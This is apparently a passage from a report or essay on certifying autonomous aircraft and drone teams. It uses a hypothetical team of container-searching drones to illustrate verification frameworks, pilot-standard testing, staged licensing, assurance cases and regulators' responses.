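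The drone also needs to recognise a real emergency. A faulty temperature sensor could falsely indicate engine failure and cause the drone to break a rule unnecessarily. Fisher and colleagues say developers must determine when a rule should give way, how the system will recognise such a case, and what it should then do.

They argue that the framework can extend to groups, but their case studies cover machines that can operate alone. If two drones had engine trouble, both might choose to land on the same patch of water. Each would have applied its principles correctly, but the team would still need a rule for which drone gives way.

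### What the framework demands of people

Fisher and colleagues want regulators to write rules that software developers can check, since present rules are written for human readers, who fill in what is obvious. Regulators should specify what the system must obey, what its parts should achieve together and what it must never do. They should also specify how busy the system will be, because otherwise an automated air traffic controller could avoid conflicts by grounding every aircraft. The container drones would need a similar requirement, such as a minimum area to search in a day when the weather permits.

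Regulators would also have to reconcile national rules that contradict each other. If machines from different manufacturers have to cooperate, the companies may need to disclose information they regard as secret.

Engineers would have to track every assumption and its source, update the verification when the system changes, and turn a verified design into an argument that convinces a regulator, which includes showing that the verification tools work. Researchers have more basic work to do because they still lack good methods for working out which properties to verify, checking components that learn, and handling large numbers of agents. Fisher and colleagues also ask for systems that can explain themselves, and suggest that for safety-critical machines, explaining to regulators how the system works may matter more than explaining single actions to users.

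The framework is a plan for producing evidence, and nobody has yet used it to certify a system in any of the case studies. Its main practical benefit for the drone team would be to make weak evidence about emergencies visible even when the proof about rules is strong.

### Holding the agent to a pilot's standard

The manufacturer of a crewed aircraft can assume that a qualified crew will fly it. Webster and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that this assumption no longer holds when software replaces the pilot. British guidance at the time required unmanned aircraft to be at least as safe as crewed ones, but regulators had not settled how a manufacturer should show that the software's decisions were safe enough.

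The airframe and the automatic flight controls already have a route to certification, so the researchers' proposal deals mainly with the agent. To earn a licence, a pilot must learn to make the decisions that the Rules of the Air require, so developers should show that the agent makes them too. The researchers did this for three rules and described the result as one piece of evidence, not enough for certification by itself.

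One objection is that a pilot's licence depends on much more than the rulebook. Costello (2020) describes the qualification of military pilots as largely a process of trust. Naval officials use engineering methods to decide whether an aircraft is safe with a qualified pilot, but a commanding officer who qualifies the pilot trusts the pilot's decisions when something goes wrong. People also interpret rules as they work. *Advanced Automated Glass Cockpit Certification* cites field studies in which both novices and experts did this, with novices adapting the norms to what they could manage with limited knowledge.

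Some of a pilot's competence is so ordinary that no examiner tests it. For example, Fisher and colleagues point out that a pilot would notice if a wing came off. No rule requires the pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has two wings, and there may be no sensor to detect a missing one. An agent might therefore detect only that the aircraft had become unstable, and choose a manoeuvre that needs both wings.

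Their answer is to write the unstated competence down, by asking four questions about the human job:

1. What does the licence test? Developers can assess flying skills in simulation. A written exam is useless for software that can memorise the answers, so they should test knowledge through situations in which the agent has to apply it.
2. What does the licence take for granted? This includes common sense, experience and a wish to survive.
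3. Which laws apply, and when would a good pilot be right to break them?
4. What do the controls and displays assume about their user? They may rely on human hands, human reaction times or a person's ability to work out the common cause of several alarms.

Some human requirements can be dropped, since an agent has no pride to make it ignore criticism of its flying.

For the container drones, the second question might lead developers to consider smoke. A pilot who saw smoke rising from a platform would keep away even if nobody had reported a fire, but a drone that recognises only containers and aircraft would fly through it. Developers can then add a requirement for smoke and test it, but no list of requirements will cover everything a pilot would understand on sight.

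The objection therefore still holds. An examiner can infer a lot about a human pilot from a short flight test because long experience shows what people who pass can usually do. No such experience exists for a new agent, which might handle every tested emergency perfectly and fail in a slightly different one that any pilot would recognise. Independent testers could reduce this risk by inventing situations the developers have never seen, and an authority could limit the drones to places where a problem the agent fails to recognise would do little harm.

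Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) argues that AI that replaces a pilot must perform at least as well and as safely as a human, including in uncertain environments and unforeseen situations. Test pilots have long used rating scales to assess aircraft, and *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, a talk hosted by the Society of Experimental Test Pilots, discusses one for automated tasks. Ratings of when people had to step in could help identify the limits of an agent's competence.

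The comparison with a human pilot is weakest for the team. The Rules of the Air cover how the pilot of one aircraft should avoid another, but not how eight drones should divide a search area or which subteam should take over from a damaged one. A formation leader is the closer human counterpart, so developers would have to look at what air forces expect of such leaders as well as at the requirements for an ordinary pilot's licence.

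### Widening permission in stages

In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) suggest that an authority license a system for specific missions, surroundings and ways of operating. A new driver's licence is similarly limited, since it covers a car but not a bus. Licensing a system would mean that the authority had enough confidence in it for that use, without claiming that anyone had proved it dependable beyond all doubt.

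Their example is a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route and has most trouble with high winds and tall obstacles. The authority might first allow it to fly in light winds over flat ground, then in either stronger winds or among obstacles, and finally in both together. For the container drones, the stages might be:

1. One radar drone and one camera drone search in daylight and light wind, far from any platform, and the operator approves each change of plan.
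2. The pair may fly in stronger wind or near platforms, but not both.
3. The pair may do both.
4. Four drones, and later eight, may regroup without asking the operator.

Certifying by degrees is an older idea. Guy Boy's *"Human-like" System Certification and Evaluation* described certifying knowledge-intensive systems as an incremental process in which people evaluate the system in particular situations. *PRODEC for human systems integration of increasingly autonomous systems* (Boy, Masson and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to design, refining scenarios step by step with virtual prototypes. Tate and colleagues add explicit limits on what the machine may do at each stage.

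### What triggers the next stage

Tate and colleagues do not specify how many missions a system must complete before it moves to the next stage. The authority widens the licence when the evidence gives it enough confidence in the system under the new conditions. This evidence can include proofs, test results, comparisons of actual with expected behaviour, and the system's record in similar conditions. Developers can also get a licence earlier by finding narrower conditions in which the system already works well.

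A good record at one stage can be poor evidence that the drones are ready for the next. Suppose the two drones complete 300 missions without coming too close to a helicopter, but a helicopter comes near in only six. Six successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 percent per encounter. Before allowing flights near platforms, the authority should ask for many more encounters, in simulation and in airspace closed to other traffic.

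The reasons for each success matter too. *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019), a later summary of the approach, gives the example of a machine that hits a tree. The machine may have failed to see the tree, to recognise it as a tree, to understand that it could not pass through it or to plan a way round it. It may also have hit the tree to avoid something worse. Each cause needs a different repair. Tate argues that if testers measure the machine's reasoning and find that it consistently acts for the right reasons, an authority can be more confident about how it will behave in untested situations.

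Assessing the reasons for an agent's decisions would favour belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, whose logs can record that a drone detected a helicopter, predicted its course and chose the avoidance plan. A drone that avoided six helicopters only because its route happened to turn away each time would have the same safety record as one that chose to avoid them, but there would be much weaker evidence that it would avoid the next. Even an agent that decides for good reasons may behave badly in a new situation, because it may have no plan for it.

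Tate also suggests licensing people and machines together. An operator qualified to supervise four drones would need further evidence before supervising eight, especially since the German project's operators lost their overview when supervising more than six.

### Losing a licence and changing the software

A change in requirements or design can invalidate the argument behind a licence. Tate and colleagues warn that developers then have to do the work twice, once to make the change and again to re-license the system. Even when nobody has deliberately changed anything, the authority could recall an agent that learns if monitoring shows it departing more often from the standard for good behaviour.

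After a system changes, developers repeat tests to check whether it is still dependable. The new licence may cover more, fewer or different conditions than the old one. If a system that learns in service ends up with a narrower licence, developers may be able to restore its original version. If the eight drones in a team learned separately, the authority could have to assess eight different versions.

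If the container drones' developers change the plan for merging two subteams, the authority could move the team back to a stage at which the operator approves every merger. The team would stay there until the developers had repeated the proofs and simulations that involve regrouping. Tate and colleagues say that a strong theory of combining evidence would reduce the repeated work, but they do not have one.

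Decision software changed quickly in a US flight-test programme. Aerospace America reports that AI agents flew the X-62A, an experimental aircraft, within 610 metres of an F-16 at closing speeds of up to 1,931 kilometres per hour. The developers changed about 100,000 lines of software across 21 flights and included measures to avoid collisions with the ground and other aircraft. This suggests that developers can keep changing an agent in a test programme if other safeguards limit what it can do. The programme offers little guidance on how much evidence an authority should require after each update to a drone in ordinary service.

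Another weakness of staged licensing is that, even with more testing, the first flights at each new stage expose people to a team with no operating record in the new conditions. The authority must judge whether simulation and closed-airspace tests are close enough to those conditions, and it may face pressure to keep widening a licence that a company already depends on.

### An argument for the whole team

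An assurance case connects claims to evidence through an argument that reviewers can examine. In an example from Tate and colleagues, the claim that a system will not crash into obstacles depends on a lower-level claim that it can detect buildings in flight. Fisher and colleagues cite a review of 82 publications, which found that assurance cases are common in transport, energy, medicine and military projects.

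For the container drones, a main claim might be that the team does not endanger helicopters. Four lower claims could support it: each drone detects helicopters in time, its agent chooses to avoid them, its flight controls carry out the manoeuvre, and one drone's manoeuvre does not endanger another drone. Developers can easily overlook the last claim if they write a separate case for each drone.

The argument also has to combine the failure rates correctly. If each of the four claims fails in no more than one encounter in 1,000, then no more than four encounters in 1,000 will involve a failure, even if the failures are related. Multiplying the failure rates of the agent and a separate safety monitor that backs it up gives a much lower figure, but the assurance case would need evidence that the two fail independently, which is doubtful if they rely on the same sensor.

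### Behaviour that appears only in the team

Tate and colleagues suggest judging emergent behaviour with a "normative oracle", which combines a standard for good behaviour, a way of comparing the system with that standard, and a score. Testers can use it without knowing the best action in advance. For example, they can easily tell afterwards that a vehicle got stuck on rough ground, even though a good route may be hard to choose.

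For the drone team, one such check could measure how many subteams enter the same corridor, and another how often the drones regroup without making progress. Developers would run these checks on simulated missions with different team sizes, losses and message delays. They could start with one real agent and simplified models of the others, then replace the models with real agents one at a time. If crowding appeared only after the fourth replacement, they would have a clue to its cause.

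The checks let developers accept surprising behaviour that does no harm. For example, two subteams might start sharing radar reports in a way nobody planned, finish sooner and still keep a safe distance.

Developers may later build a successful check into the drones, for example by making subteams regroup whenever a corridor becomes crowded. This creates new behaviour that needs its own check, since the rule could set off one regrouping after another. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787 that arose in a similar way. The software checked whether packets of transponder data were correctly aligned and corrected those that were not. Nobody had set a standard for the correction routine or monitored it in testing, so the developers did not know how often it ran or how long recovery took.

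### Claims and evidence for the drone team

The table gives seven claims that an authority might expect to find in an assurance case for the container drones.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Drones avoid helicopters | Proof of the agent's choices; simulated and real encounters | How often the sensors miss a helicopter at sea |
| Every subteam has a radar and a camera after a loss | Proof of the regrouping rules; simulations that remove drones | Results with late, lost and false messages |
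| Subteams do not crowd one another | Team-level checks on many missions; shared route monitoring | An agreed limit, and evidence for every permitted team size |
| Operators can follow the team's behaviour | Questions during paused missions; time needed to notice and correct problems | Tests of larger teams with operators who did not help design them |
| The team searches well enough | Comparison with the best possible search; ratings by several experts | An agreed minimum performance |
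| Drones act acceptably when no rule applies | Proof that they follow stated priorities; unfamiliar test situations | An accepted way to test such decisions |
| An update does not make the team unsafe | Records linking evidence to software; repeated tests | Results for teams with mixed software versions |

The claim about operators needs a more precise definition than "the operator understood the display". Sherry (2025) compares the time a problem takes to become dangerous with the time needed to prevent the danger, both measured from when the problem arises. The second period includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do, acting and waiting for the machine to respond.

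Suppose a drone and a helicopter will come dangerously close in 40 seconds. An operator takes 15 seconds to notice, 8 to decide and 2 to send a command, and the drone takes 10 to turn. That totals 35 seconds, leaving 5 to spare. If 35 seconds is the average, some operators will be too late. Testers should report how often the drone turns in time, and repeat the test with several drones needing attention at once.

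Sherry considers this kind of intervention very difficult with nearly autonomous systems. In one of his scenarios, speed sensors occasionally freeze, their readings disagree and the autopilot disconnects. The pilots then receive a stream of error messages without knowing what is wrong. A drone operator who had been watching a calm screen could face the same problem.

Testers also need to know what the operator was thinking. The Institute for Defense Analyses calls for tests that reveal how both the people and the machines in a team make decisions. Otherwise, testers might credit an operator who sent the right command because of a misunderstanding.

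### Responses from authorities

GE Aerospace has made the most direct attempt to put such an argument before a civil regulator. Aerospace America reports that the company submitted to the FAA what it describes as the first recorded attempt to produce certification evidence for AI-based aerospace systems using the Overarching Properties. These require developers to show that they have defined the intended behaviour correctly, that the system behaves that way, and that anything extra in it causes no unacceptable harm. The demonstration plan left in a drone's plan library would be a problem under the third requirement.

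NASA, the FAA and other agencies are evaluating the properties as the basis for an alternative way to comply with certification rules. The GE report is a trial of the method, and submitting it did not amount to an approval.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives testers guidance on systems that operate with little or no human involvement, but it does not license any particular system. EASA's plan to start with fixed models in less critical functions resembles staged licensing, though it widens permission for a whole class of technology at once. A company with a team of container-finding drones would still have to agree with the authority on what evidence would move them from one stage to the next.
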